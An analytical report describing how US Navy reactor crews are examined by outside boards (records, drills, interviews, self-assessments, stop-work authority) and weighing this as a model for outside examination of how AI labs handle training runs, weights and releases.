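# Examining how AI labs operate: the naval reactor safeguards examination as a model

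## What does a reactor safeguards examination examine, and what would be its counterpart at an AI lab?

In a reactor safeguards examination, examiners from outside the ship check how well the crew of a nuclear-powered US Navy vessel runs its reactor plant. They use drills, records, written tests and interviews. A crew takes the examination before it starts a new ship's reactor for the first time, and then about once a year while the ship is in service.

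"Safeguards" here means reactor safety. The word has another, probably better-known nuclear meaning: the international accounting of uranium and plutonium that inspectors use to check that no state diverts material to weapons. The naval examinations are unrelated to that accounting. AI companies use the word for the filters and refusals that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests.

In a naval reactor safeguards examination, the examiners judge the people who run the reactor. That focus makes the practice interesting to people who oversee AI companies. Much of the outside scrutiny of these companies goes to their models, and it is an open question how much should go to the way the companies work.

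### Naval Reactors and the crews

Naval Reactors is a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it answers for every reactor in the US fleet. In its own overview, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), as the office and its network of laboratories, shipyards and schools are formally known, counted 97 reactors in operation at the end of 2024. The fleet then had 11 nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and 66 nuclear-powered submarines. (A carrier has two reactors, which explains part of the gap between the number of ships and the number of reactors.)

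Federal statute makes Naval Reactors responsible for the research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and final disposal of the Navy's reactors, and for selecting, training and assigning the people who work on them. In civilian nuclear power, one company typically designs a reactor, another runs it, and a separate government regulator inspects both. Naval Reactors does a good part of all three jobs under a single director, a four-star admiral who also holds a post in the Department of Energy.

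It does not run the ships, though; each ship's commanding officer is responsible for everything aboard, including the reactor. On a submarine, the engineering department operates the plant under an engineer officer, while a carrier has a separate reactor department. The department is divided into watch sections, teams that take turns at the controls, and a submarine usually has three. While a section is on duty, its engineering officer of the watch is in charge of the plant and must put it into a safe condition if the readings become abnormal.

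NASA (2003), a study of which Navy methods the space agency could borrow, gives the fullest public description of how the system fits together. A Naval Reactors official helped write the descriptive part and vouched for its accuracy, so it is a good guide to how the Navy organizes the system but a weaker one to how well the system works. Operators train for more than a year before they qualify, and they must requalify by written examination every two years. The commanding officer, the second-in-command and the engineer officer are exempt from requalifying, but they directly oversee the training and teach many of the sessions. Someone else therefore has to judge how well they do this, which is part of the outside examiners' job.

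### Two examinations, two sets of examiners

The Reactor Safeguards Examination (RSE) comes before a new ship's reactor first goes critical. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, which is its normal operating state. Reaching criticality for the first time is a major event for a crew. In *Former Reactor Department Officer Returns to PCU John F. Kennedy*, a military news story from DVIDS, an officer who served in the new carrier's reactor department from 2022 to 2024 recalled how hard the department worked to prepare for it.

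The crew of a new nuclear-powered ship starts its reactor while shipyard workers are still aboard finishing the ship. *Pre Delivery*, a chapter from an older edition of the U.S. Navy's fleet manual, allows only the ship's own crew to operate the ship during dockside tests and sea trials. Because the crew has never run this particular plant, Naval Reactors first sends a team from its headquarters to examine whether they can. The director must then personally authorise the start-up. According to NASA, headquarters also examines a crew before it operates a reactor again after a refuelling overhaul, the long shipyard period in which workers replace the reactor's fuel.

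The Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board (NPEB) conducts the Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination (ORSE) on ships already in service. The board consists of experienced nuclear officers and belongs to the fleet, not to Naval Reactors' headquarters. It examines to standards that the director of Naval Reactors sets, and it reports in parallel to the ship's higher command and to Naval Reactors.

People often run the two examinations together and suppose that headquarters conducts both. Even the Navy's own writers get this wrong. Pacheco (2015), in *Truman Completes Reactor Safeguard Examination*, an official story from the public affairs office of the carrier Harry S. Truman, attributed the ORSE to the Department of Energy. The slip is easy to understand, given that Naval Reactors is half a Department of Energy office, writes the standards and receives the results. But the examiners in the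 same story are all naval officers, two of them former submarine commanders. (Pacheco also counts eight inspectors and then lists ten, so it is perhaps not a text to lean on for organisational detail.)

The confusion matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. For crews of ships in service, one body writes the standard and another applies it, but before a reactor's first start-up or a start-up after refuelling, the office that designed the reactor conducts the examination itself.

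The two examinations also look at somewhat different things. An RSE mainly tests readiness, because before a first start-up the crew has never run the plant at power and there is no operating history to inspect. The headquarters team has to rely mostly on what the sailors know and on what they can do in drills that do not need a running reactor. An ORSE can examine the crew's habits, because a ship in service has a year or so of logs, maintenance records and training records. NASA describes the ORSE as concentrating on day-to-day operations and on whether the crew follows written procedures.

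### Inspecting the machine and inspecting the conduct

Naval Reactors also tests the reactor plant itself, in a separate programme. NASA describes seven phases for a newly built plant. Workers first check that every component is where the drawings show it, down to the pipe hangers and wiring insulation. They calibrate the instruments. They test each system alone and then together with the systems connected to it, first at low temperature and pressure and later hot. Then the crew takes the reactor critical, technicians calibrate the nuclear instruments a final time, and the ship goes to sea. Throughout, engineers compare their measurements with limits fixed in advance. The tests are meant to establish that the builders installed the plant properly and that it performs as designed.

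The crew's examination comes midway through this programme, just before the reactor first goes critical. The reactor could not go critical until the crew passed, even if the plant had passed every earlier test.

An alarm on the reactor panel illustrates why the Navy examines both the equipment and the crew. A technician can test the alarm by feeding in a false signal and seeing whether it sounds at the right setting. A working alarm will pass, but the test doesn't show what the watch section does when the alarm goes off at three in the morning. The sailors may look for the cause, or they may silence the alarm, write nothing down and carry on. If they do that often enough, the panel fills up with lights that everyone has learned to ignore.

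At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power station where a reactor partly melted in 1979, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident began, and about 100 more came on at its onset, according to NASA. Naval Reactors tries to prevent such a buildup of alarms in two ways. Its designers include only alarms that need a response from an operator, and the crew must tell the commanding officer about any unexpected alarm they cannot clear. An engineer can verify the first from the drawings, but to verify the second, an examiner has to read the log, stand in the control room during a drill, or ask a junior operator what happens when an alarm won't clear.

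Examining the crew's conduct involves some inspection of the equipment. The examining board's checklist includes the cleanliness of the plant, and its members review how the ship handles maintenance. They look at the equipment as evidence about the crew. A dripping valve, for example, may be a sign that the crew lets valves leak, and replacing the seal would not change that habit.

### The counterpart at an AI lab

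The AI labs in this report are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Explaining what their equivalent of a reactor crew might be requires a few terms.

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A *training run* is a computation that produces the weights, and it can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Later, shorter runs change them. A *release* makes a model, or a change to one, available to users, who may be the lab's own staff. A lab can therefore release a model internally well before any customer sees it.

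A *model evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer system or whether it deceives the person it works for. An *audit* is broader. An auditor from outside the lab gathers evidence, compares it with a standard and reports what falls short. The term doesn't specify what the evidence should be about, so an auditor might evaluate the model, read the lab's policies or watch the engineers work.

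A model evaluation resembles the Navy's seven-phase test programme in that it yields facts about the product. The counterpart of the crew is everyone who handles weights, training runs and releases, including the engineers on call during a run, the security staff who decide who gets access, and the managers who approve a launch. Their *operational conduct* is what they actually do, rather than what the written procedures require. An *examination of conduct* would be an outside check on that conduct, using much the same methods as the naval examination.

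Suppose a lab tests whether a new model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A filter screens users' questions before they reach the model, and with the filter running, almost nothing harmful gets through. The result is sound, and the lab releases the model. Two weeks later, some customers complain that responses are slow. An engineer on night duty switches the filter off for those customers, intending to restore it in the morning, and goes off shift without telling anyone. If the evaluators repeated their test in their own set-up, where the filter is still on, they would get the same good score. The weakness is that one tired person could turn the filter off alone, and the next shift had no way of noticing. An examiner could find that out by checking the record of changes or by staging the situation as a drill.

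The example is invented, and it slightly overstates the case for examining conduct, because evaluators testing the live service might also catch the fault if they happened to test it as one of the affected customers while the filter was off. It is also a simple case because a person made the mistake. Labs now hand part of their work to software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, and these may run on the same model the lab sells. An auditor who evaluates the product then also learns something about an agent that does some of the lab's work, which has no naval parallel. But the evaluation doesn't show what permissions the staff gave the agent or whether anybody reads its logs.

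The comparison is also weak in other ways. Under the Navy's rules in *Pre Delivery*, one named officer takes custody of a new ship's nuclear fuel at a definite point before the first sea trial. A reactor core is a single object that stays in place, but model weights are easy to copy and a lab may keep many versions on many machines, so it is less obvious who could hold custody of them in the same sense. Naval examiners can also judge a crew against detailed written procedures developed over decades of work on similar plants, whereas AI labs change their methods from month to month.

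Both kinds of naval examination could have an equivalent at an AI lab. Examiners could check a lab before a particular large step, such as starting a major training run or releasing a new model, as they check a crew before its reactor first goes critical. Or they could visit at regular intervals, whatever the lab was planning. The established labs have been training and releasing models for years, so examiners on a regular visit would at least have a history to read, if the labs had kept records.

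The naval analogy cannot settle whether auditors of AI labs should examine operational conduct as a separate task from testing the models. The case for doing so depends on whether auditors can learn something from conduct that evaluations miss, whether existing audits already cover it, and whether anyone competent could do the work and get a lab to act on the results. Opponents could dispute any of these points, or argue that the naval examinations achieve less than their reputation suggests. They could also object that skilled auditors are scarce, and that reading change records would take time away from testing a model that may be the larger danger.

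## What happens during a naval examination?

An ORSE takes two or three days, normally with the ship at sea. The examiners work from a detailed checklist, which according to NASA includes the crew's training, knowledge, safety records and ability to find its own faults. Pacheco wrote in 2015 that examinations took place every 12 to 15 months. The crew usually knows the date long in advance, but the board makes some surprise visits with only a few days' notice.

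### The sequence of an ORSE

The examiners start by reading the engineering department's records since the last ORSE. Meanwhile, the whole department takes a written examination.

Casualty drills follow. In naval engineering a *casualty* is an accident or equipment failure, such as a fire, a steam leak or the loss of a pump, whether or not anyone is hurt. On a submarine, the three watch sections rotate through the drills. Each section operates the plant for one set, stands by as reinforcements for another, and supplies monitors who help run the exercise for a third, so the crew stages much of its own examination. On the Truman, the sailor who coordinated the ship's drills helped the examiners put their scenarios together, and told Pacheco that the examiners know which situations they need to see and the ship's job is to provide them.

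After the drills, the examiners interview selected members of the department about the plant and watch others do planned work, such as maintenance. At the end, the board reviews its results with the commanding officer and stresses the weaknesses. The Truman's crew did not expect official results for several more weeks, so the commanding officer presumably hears the main findings at this meeting and receives a formal report later.

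### A two-day rehearsal, hour by hour

No timetable for an ORSE seems to be public, but the older edition of the U.S. Navy's fleet maintenance manual has a sample timetable for a similar event, the Pre-RSE, which is a two-day rehearsal for the RSE. The ship's immediate superiors run the rehearsal, and their team includes the future captain of the next ship under construction nearby, who will soon face the same thing. The manual dates from the 1990s, and its sample rosters list sailors who reported for duty in 1991 and 1992, so the details may well have changed.

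The manual advises the rehearsal team to follow a plan similar to the one headquarters uses, so the sample is a fair guide to an RSE of the period. It is a less accurate guide to an ORSE, because examiners there can use an operating plant and its records.

The rehearsal normally takes place six to eight weeks before the reactor first goes critical. *Integrated Fleet Maintenance*, another volume of the manual, has a similar sequence for submarines that spend more than six months in a shipyard. For these submarines, the rehearsal comes six weeks before criticality and the headquarters examination four weeks before, which leaves the crew two weeks to fix any problems found in the rehearsal.

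The sample timetable, slightly simplified, runs as follows.

| Day | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:00–08:00 | Examiners arrive and meet the captain, second-in-command and engineer officer |
| 1 | 08:00–10:00 | Laboratory technicians take water samples under observation |
| 1 | 10:00–13:00 | Individual interviews; from 11:30, observed routine work by Section II and inspection of the equipment |
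| 1 | 13:30–15:30 | More interviews and observed work, including radiation-dose measurements |
| 1 | 15:30–16:30 | Briefing of the drill team; examiners' own meeting |
| 1 | 16:30–18:00 | Drills for Section III |
| 1 | 18:30–20:00 | Drills for Section I |
| 2 | 08:00–10:00 | Last individual interviews; group interviews; review of training and qualification records |
| 2 | 10:00–12:00 | Seminar with Section I; review of administration |
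| 2 | 12:30–16:30 | Examiners prepare their critique |
| 2 | 16:30–17:30 | Critique |

Drills take up three hours of the two days, less than the four hours the examiners get to prepare their critique. Section II has no drills in this version and does the observed routine work instead. There is no slot for a written test, although the manual counts written tests among the minimum contents of a Pre-RSE, so a ship would have to find time for them.

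Interviews fill much more of the timetable. Five examiners take one subject each:

- fluids, meaning the systems that carry water, steam and oil
- reactor theory
- electrical systems
- chemistry and radiological controls
- integrated plant operations, or how all the systems behave together

The examiners sit in borrowed offices, the captain's among them, and see people in half-hour slots, usually one at a time but sometimes two or three together. The sample sheets have 55 slots between them. Engineering officers of the watch fill 21 of these, because they alone have to face all five examiners. The sailors who work on the reactor's controls get reactor theory and electrical systems, while those in the machinery division get only fluids. (The sample is not consistent about when all this starts. The timetable has 10 a.m., and four of the five interviewers' sheets have 8 a.m. It is a template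 for ships to adapt.)

The notice forbids the crew to discuss the interviews until every interview is over. The sheets show the same examiner asking about the same subject from morning until mid-afternoon, so without the rule a sailor who finishes at 8:30 could tell the two o'clock candidate what to study. The sample notice includes no specific means of enforcing the rule and relies on the crew's discipline.

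Before the examiners begin, the ship gives them information about itself in the enclosures to the notice. These include a roster with each sailor's qualifications and, for those still training for a watch station, the percentage they have completed. They also list the systems that the shipyard has not yet handed over, the parts of each drill that the crew will have to simulate, and the department's known deficiencies.

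The sample entries on that list are mundane. Shift work has delayed some qualifications, and the captain has written to the department about the interviews still to be done. Some people who failed earlier written exams have not yet retaken them. The electrical division has accidentally destroyed an out-of-date maintenance schedule. A crew that reports destroying a schedule it no longer needed evidently sets a low threshold for what counts as a deficiency, and the manual presents this as the model to follow.

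A list of this kind saves the examiners from rediscovering what the crew already knows. When examiners find a fault that is on the list, they can ask what the crew is doing about it. If the fault isn't on the list, they learn that the crew either overlooked it or kept quiet about it. According to NASA, headquarters uses self-assessments the same way at the shipyards and training sites it evaluates, and examiners mark a site down if its self-assessment missed a problem.

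### What each method can reveal

Laboratory technicians regularly sample and test the reactor's cooling water, since the wrong chemistry can damage the plant. This job is convenient for comparing the methods because almost every part of an examination can involve it.

Only the records, not the drills or interviews, cover the weeks when no examiner was aboard. An examiner can check the log to see whether technicians took each sample when it was due, and whether a reading drifted for months before anyone remarked on it. But the crew writes the log and can invent entries, as sailors on the submarine USS Hampton did with their weekly water tests, according to the Associated Press' *11 Aboard Navy Sub Disciplined for Fraud, Cheating* (2015).

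Examiners also watch a technician draw the sample, because the log entry looks the same whether the technician followed the written procedure or skipped half of it. An examiner who stands beside the technician with the procedure open can see which steps the technician leaves out. But the technician knows the examiner is there, so observation is good evidence that someone can do the job properly and much weaker evidence that they usually do.

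Examiners can also ask to see a job done under awkward conditions. The Naval Submarine League's *Why These Concepts are Incompatible*, an undated prize essay by a submarine junior officer, describes a missile submarine on which the ORSE board consistently wanted to see a certain engineering procedure done from the most restrictive starting conditions, where it took longer and was easier to get wrong. The captain's standing orders forbade doing it that way, but the crew regularly practised it for the board. An examiner could fairly say that the hard version is the better test, but it tests what the crew can manage and reveals little about how the ship normally does the job.

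The written examination is the only component that puts the same questions to everyone. Interviews go to selected people and each drill involves one watch section, so a weak sailor could slip past both. With a whole department's papers in hand, an examiner can tell whether one technician doesn't know the chemistry limits or whether none of them do, and the second would point to a fault in the ship's training. Most ships also set their own written tests at least monthly, according to NASA, so the examiners can compare a crew's scores on the ship's papers with its scores on theirs. A wide gap would suggest that the ship's own tests are too easy. (That comparison is an inference from the two facts; no public source describes the board making it.)

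A written test is also easy to compromise. *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* (Garamone, 2014) reported that the Navy was investigating about 30 of the 150 watch-standers at its reactor training unit in Charleston for allegedly cheating on a written qualification exam. Senior enlisted operators had allegedly shared the exam among themselves. The exam was not an ORSE, but any written test has the same weakness, because someone who has already seen the questions can give a good answer without understanding it.

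An interviewer can follow up on a correct answer. For example, if a technician gives the correct limit for an impurity in the water, the examiner can ask why the limit is there, then what the technician would do if two samples disagreed, and then what would happen if the officer on watch told them to ignore the higher reading. A person who has only memorised the procedure eventually runs out of answers. Memorising the steps may be enough on an ordinary day, but understanding them matters when something happens that they don't cover, or when a tired technician decides that one of them is pointless.

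The junior officer in the Naval Submarine League essay complained that in an ORSE each sailor sits alone with an inspector, off watch and uncomfortable, and that these interviews do not show how people operate the ship. The officer preferred the submarine force's tactical inspection, in which inspectors question sailors at their stations while they work. The criticism seems right about what the interviews miss, but they do test understanding, and examiners have to assess practice through the other components. Questioning people on watch could test some understanding and some practice, although there is a limit to how long an inspector can sensibly question someone who is operating a reactor.

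Only a drill tests the section as a team. If an alarming water reading comes in just as a pump fails, the technician has to report the reading, somebody has to hear the report over everything else, and the engineering officer of the watch has to decide which problem comes first. They might each do well in an interview and still fail to pass the message along. Time pressure also exposes habits that a calm conversation hides, such as an officer's tendency to stop listening once he has settled on an explanation.

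The examiners also tour the equipment, which gives them physical evidence, such as leaks, that is harder to dispute than logs. But a crew can clean a compartment much faster than it can change how it maintains one. The whole crew of the junior officer's submarine stayed up cleaning the engine room for the last 12 hours before one inspection.

### Drills that everyone expects

The cleaning came at the end of a long period of preparation. By the junior officer's account, a submarine spends three to ten weeks preparing for a scheduled ORSE. On the officer's second submarine, the work began the day the ship left on patrol, two months before the examination. The crew ran two sets of drills a day, five days a week, and later three sets a day. Each man also had six to 12 hours of training a week. Only about one drill in 14 covered anything other than nuclear engineering, which is a worryingly low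 share for a warship.

Carriers also prepare for the examination. A mobile training team visited the Truman's reactor department every quarter and covered the same material as the ORSE. Just after the October examination, the department's leading chief petty officer told Pacheco that the department would soon begin preparing for the team's next visit, in January.

Much of this is training, and a crew that has practised hundreds of drills is presumably better at handling casualties than one that has not. But it is doubtful how closely the practice resembles a real emergency. On the second submarine, the captain wrote scripts for the people with leading parts in the engineering drills, specifying exactly what to say, to whom and when. He also spent hours deciding which watch section would get each drill in the examination, matching sections to the scripts they could best follow. The ship received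 a grade of "excellent". Everyone also knew when a drill was about to start, and the fire team was standing ready in its protective gear before the simulated fire began.

If the account is accurate, the examiners on that ship saw how well the sailors had memorized their scripts but could not have learned much about how the section would handle an unscripted fault. The arrangement also depended on the ship's control over which section performed the drills. If the examiners had picked the section themselves, or changed the fault halfway through, most of the scripts would have been useless.

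This account comes from one officer's essay arguing for reform. The officer had seen ORSEs on three ships under five commands and thought that all of them prepared along these lines to some extent, but did not believe that every ship went so far. There is no public survey to check that against. The essay is also more favourable to the examinations than these stories suggest. The officer accepts that outside inspection is necessary and reports that ships normally do very well on surprise ORSEs, with somewhat lower grades than they might have earned on a scheduled one.

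That comparison is probably the most useful evidence in the essay, although it comes without figures. Ships' performance apparently did not collapse in surprise examinations, as it would have if the scheduled ones measured little except cramming. Preparation raised the grade of crews that were already competent, so a scheduled grade overstated their everyday standard by an unknown amount. The officer proposed giving every ship no more than 72 hours' notice and varying the interval between examinations from eight to 22 months, with an average of 14. Captains would then have no date to prepare for, and readiness would no longer peak at the inspection and fall afterwards.

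### Grades, and what follows a failure

An ORSE ends in a grade, and there appears to have been more than one passing grade, because the essay mentions "excellent" and "outstanding" and proposes replacing the grades with a plain satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The scale may have changed since. The criteria for each grade, the pass mark for the written examination and the weight the board gives to each component do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a crew can make up for poor records with good drills.

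According to the essay, captains seemed to regard inspection results as the most important factor in their fitness reports, the evaluations that promotion boards read. The essay also implies that the Navy used the grades to judge a ship's readiness for operations and to award the Battle E, a prize for the best-performing ships. The officer thought captains went to such lengths because of these consequences, and would relax if the only possible results were pass and fail. That may be true, but a captain whose ship had only just passed would then also have less reason to improve.

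If a crew fails an RSE, its reactor stays shut down. There is no comparable public rule for ships already in service. The closest is a general description by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the naval reactor programme and directed it for more than three decades. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) told a House subcommittee that he reviewed the results of all inspections of crews in the fleet, including those by the examining boards. He said the programme's principles included systematically following up on deficiencies and removing people who did not meet its standards.

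Both are statements of policy from the man in charge, who did not tie either to a particular examination grade. They make it likely that a bad ORSE had consequences for the people responsible, but they don't establish what those consequences were or whether the programme still works the same way almost half a century later.

It is not public whether a ship that fails an ORSE must shut down its reactor or return to port, how long the crew has before the board comes back, or whether the captain or the engineer officer normally loses the job. *Integrated Fleet Maintenance* cites a Navy instruction, OPNAVINST 3540.3, for the examination before criticality. The instruction might answer some of these questions, but it does not seem to be publicly available.

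Official news stories are little help in judging how well a ship did. Pacheco's story appeared eight days after the Truman's examination ended, while the crew was still waiting for the official results, and its headline reported only that the ship had completed the examination. The leading chief petty officer called it easily the best of the ten he had taken part in. He may well have been right, but readers have no grade to check his claim against.

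The Navy does not appear to publish individual ships' grades or the share of ships that fail, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the examination is to pass.

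## Who examines the crews, and what gives their findings force?

The NPEB sends a ship's grades to the command that controls the ship and to Naval Reactors, but the public never sees them. Around 1980, if a ship did worse in any category than in its last examination, its captain had to write Admiral Rickover a letter explaining the failure and committing to specific corrections, not just promising to try harder. A captain whose ship was below average in several categories could also expect a furious telephone call.

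These details come from *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), an official history written for the Department of Energy. It describes the examinations as they were towards the end of Rickover's career, so some details may have changed.

### How the fleet came to examine its own ships

In the programme's early years, headquarters examined every crew itself. Theodore Rockwell, one of Rickover's senior engineers, was mainly responsible for these examinations, which the staff called crew quizzes. A crew took one when its new ship was nearly complete, another after a refuelling, and others while the ship was in service. Headquarters still conducts the first two, and the quiz for ships in service became the ORSE.

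Rockwell wanted to examine every operating ship every two years. By the time he resigned in August 1964, the fleet was clearly becoming too large for headquarters to maintain that schedule. Officers of the nuclear fleet were the obvious replacements, since they already had the training and experience, but Rickover was reluctant to trust anyone else with reactor safety. He also lacked the authority to give them the job, because as an engineering specialist he could not give orders to the officers who operated the Navy's ships.

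Rickover's second post, as an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, solved the problem. The commission was the civilian agency then responsible for reactors, and the post gave him a duty to make sure that the operators were safe. William Wegner, who became his deputy, used the commission's mandate to work out a compromise. Fleet officers would conduct the examinations, but Rickover would choose every examiner and receive a copy of every report.

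Duncan gives no founding year for the board. The handover came some time after August 1964, and by 1979 Rickover was describing the examining boards to Congress as an established part of his programme. A single team could not examine every ship once a year, so the Navy had several boards, eventually three in the Atlantic and two in the Pacific.

One office writes the standard and a separate board applies it. This division began as a way to deal with a shortage of examiners, though it looks like a deliberate safeguard. Rickover accepted it on terms that let him keep most of the control.

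### The members and their two reporting lines

The leading examiners have held the responsibility they are judging. The board that examined a submarine around 1980 had four members. The senior one was a captain who had commanded a submarine, and the other three had been engineer officers. In 2003, NASA described a board of four to seven people, including one or two senior officers who had already held command.

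The examiners graded a ship in six categories: operations, administration, radiation control and chemistry, the material condition of the plant, cleanliness and stowage, and the crew's level of knowledge. They then gave it an overall grade. The summary that reached Rickover listed the new grades beside the previous ones and noted whether the ship had improved or "degraded".

The members had to agree on each grade, and a member who changed his mind had to explain why. Disagreements were usually three to one, but the majority did not automatically win, because the dissenter might have seen something that the others could not see from where they stood. Drills were the hardest part to grade. The examiners combined their notes into a chronology of who did what and when, so they would not mark down a sailor who had responded correctly to wrong information. A captain would find it harder to dismiss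 a finding reached this way as one inspector's opinion.

When the report was ready, often in the middle of the night, the senior examiner met privately with the ship's captain and his immediate superior, the squadron commander. They could discuss weaknesses in particular people, and the captain could give his side. A larger meeting with the ship's nuclear-trained officers followed. The formal report reached Rickover a few weeks later.

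Sending the report to two recipients presumably makes a bad result harder to suppress. A squadron commander who needs every available submarine at sea may be tempted to tolerate a mediocre engineering department, but Naval Reactors receives the same report and isn't responsible for filling the patrol schedule.

The board is external in a limited sense: its members come from outside the ship but from inside the Navy. Under Rickover, examiners and examined officers had also entered the nuclear programme with his personal approval and gone through the same schools. During the examination that Duncan describes, the visitors lunched with the ship's officers and talked about old friends and former postings. (Nobody mentioned how the examination was going.)

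Officers with this background know where a crew is likely to cut corners, and they already have the clearances to look. But they may also miss the same problems the crew misses, and they may one day serve with the people they examine. According to NASA, one body outside the Navy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, reviews the safety analyses for new naval plant designs. No public account describes a comparable outside review of the crews.

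### The other layers of oversight

The ORSE is one of several checks, most of which apply to shipyards, laboratories and training sites.

| Who checks | What they check | How often | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship or site itself | Its own work | Continuously | Correct faults and report the serious ones to the director |
| Resident field office | Shipyards, laboratories and training sites | Daily, often without notice | Stop unsafe work and demand corrections |
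| Headquarters team | Shipyards and training sites | Every two years; radiation controls every year | Issue findings that the site must resolve |
| NPEB | Crews of ships in service | About once a year | Grade the ship and report to both chains of command |

A shipyard's field office has between six and 20 people, and each of the two laboratories that design the reactors has a field office of about 70. Field office staff work at the site but are employed by headquarters. About 20 senior people from Washington evaluate a site every two years, and the director presents their findings to the site in person. NASA distinguishes major findings, which stay open until the site has formally settled them with headquarters, from minor ones, for which the site must document what it did.

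Because the field offices are ashore, a ship in service has no resident overseer, and headquarters relies on the captain's reports. The captain writes to the director every quarter while the ship is operating and every month while it is in for maintenance, and must also report any event above a set level of seriousness. The crew investigates smaller mishaps itself and writes them up. The NPEB later reads those write-ups, and its examiners are likely to notice if an investigation was superficial.

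### Grading the self-assessment

Before headquarters evaluates a shipyard or training site, the site must write an honest account of its own weaknesses. The field office reviews that account and adds its own view. The headquarters team then brings both documents to the site and does its own inspection.

In 2003 Thomas Beckett, the deputy director of Naval Reactors, and Storm Kauffman, who was in charge of reactor safety and analysis there, explained this system to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. Kauffman also vouched for NASA's description of the programme, so it is not surprising that the two accounts agree.

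Kauffman said the team asks whether a site's self-assessment is honest and deep enough. A problem the site missed therefore counts against it twice, as a fault in the work and as a fault in how the site finds problems. In a radiation drill, for example, the site's own monitors record what goes wrong, while the headquarters examiners watch the drill and the monitors. If a technician makes a mistake and the monitor overlooks it, the examiners can criticise both.

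The second penalty exists because a site's own managers are there all year and the headquarters team is not. Beckett told the board that self-assessment was a 365-day-a-year job. Headquarters expected to be able to arrive unannounced on any day and find that the managers knew their weaknesses and had a plan to address them.

Double counting gives managers a good reason to look for problems, but whether they also disclose what they find depends on how good the examiners are. Suppose a site loses one point for a fault it lists in its self-assessment and two for a fault the examiners discover. A manager who hides a fault loses two points if it is found and none otherwise, so disclosure loses fewer points on average only if the examiners find more than half of what sites hide. If examiners deduct less for faults that a site has disclosed and begun to fix, disclosure can be the better choice even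 at a lower detection rate. (These numbers are only an illustration, as the Navy does not publish its scoring.) Self-assessment therefore still requires thorough inspection, because a site with no real chance of being caught has little to lose by leaving faults out.

### The power to stop work

Field office staff can stop an operation they think is unsafe. At the shipyards and training reactors, they watch work on all three daily shifts, usually without announcing themselves.

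If a representative stops a job because a worker has no protection against a fall, the site can fix that and carry on. But if a representative has a training reactor shut down, Kauffman said, it cannot restart until the director agrees. The site has to explain to the director what went wrong and why the correction is adequate. Representatives rarely have to use this power, according to Kauffman, because the site itself initiates most stoppages. Its managers know how serious it would be for a representative to step in first.

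The longest public record of such a power comes from Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania. Naval Reactors was responsible for the reactor, and the Duquesne Light Company ran it. One of Rickover's representatives was in the control room at all times, with the authority to shut the plant down. Duncan describes the rules these men worked under:

- They could not leave the control room during a watch, except under an approved emergency procedure, or do any other work there.
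- They could not use first names with the operators or meet them socially.
- Their shifts did not match the operators' shifts, so that the same people would not always work together.

The representative on watch shut down the plant twice in 25 years, both times in 1958. In March he thought the company was cooling the reactor too quickly, and in June he found deficiencies in the nuclear instruments. Rickover took this as proof that a government representative in the control room was no great burden on a well-run station. So few shutdowns do support that, but they are weaker evidence of how much safer the representatives made the plant. The operators may have become more careful after 1958 because somebody was watching, or they may have learned to run a new plant. Some of Rickover's engineers thought he gave the representatives too much credit and the plant's designers too little. He replied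 that one incompetent person could wreck a plant no matter how well it was designed.

During the drills, NPEB members operate nothing and give no orders to anyone on watch. The captain remains responsible for the ship and can stop an exercise that is going badly. The board's influence comes afterwards, through the people who read its report. A poor record could also reduce a ship's notice of its next examination to only 48 hours, when most ships got about six months.

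### Who audits a requirement, and who can waive it

Naval Reactors does not employ career auditors. Kauffman told the board that Naval Reactors had no use for people who knew auditing but not the technical work. When headquarters audits a site's radiation controls, the team includes the engineer responsible for the radiation requirements, and usually a senior executive from the same area.

These engineers know why each rule exists, so they can tell a harmless slip from a dangerous one. They also learn which of their rules don't work in practice. But someone who wrote a requirement may be slow to see that the requirement itself is the problem. Around 1980, the shipyard audits limited the engineers' discretion by measuring performance against written instructions wherever possible. Rickover also questioned his own auditors. When two of them watched a shipyard examine a candidate for a radiation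 control job, he asked how they could tell that the yard hadn't put forward its best people.

The arrangement takes expert engineers away from their other work. Krahn, a former member of the headquarters staff, defended that kind of commitment in *Naval Reactors (NR)* (1996), a paper for the same safety board. He argued that government engineers must understand nuclear systems well enough to challenge what contractors recommend. Kauffman likewise argued that headquarters could not hold a technical discussion with the laboratories unless its staff knew as much as theirs.

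The NPEB is a partial exception, since its members apply requirements that other people wrote.

Beckett said that headquarters strongly opposed waivers, or permissions to depart from a requirement, and normally refused to consider them. If a site had a good reason for one, Naval Reactors was more likely to conclude that the requirement was too narrow and broaden it. This makes an examiner's job much easier. If every site had many exceptions, examiners would have to work out which rules still applied before they could say that anyone had broken one.

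The policy depends on someone who is willing to change a bad rule. Beckett gave an example from the early 1950s, when the first prototype reactor had so many automatic safety interlocks that it kept shutting itself down, and Rickover had some of the interlocks disabled. An outside examiner without authority over the requirements could only have reported that the interlocks were working.

### The examination and the authority behind it

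Much of what makes a naval crew take an ORSE seriously comes from outside the examination. An examiner in another field, such as AI, could copy most of the examination but would need another source of power to compel a response.

At Naval Reactors, that power comes from the director's control over who enters and stays in the nuclear programme, over the technical requirements, and over the first start-up of each new ship's reactor. Payment terms at the design laboratories also help. According to Beckett, the contractors that ran the laboratories earned a predetermined fee with no bonus for finishing early, so they gained nothing by cutting corners. Shipbuilders' contracts did reward low cost and speed.

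Under Rickover, much of this authority was personal and not very secure. From the early 1960s, he could keep his post only if the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to reappoint him every two years, and his allies in Congress had to work hard to keep him there. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *History of Naval Reactors*, President Reagan signed an executive order the day after Rickover retired in 1982. The order gave his successors eight-year terms and the power to set and enforce their own safety standards. Congress wrote the order's provisions into law in 1984.

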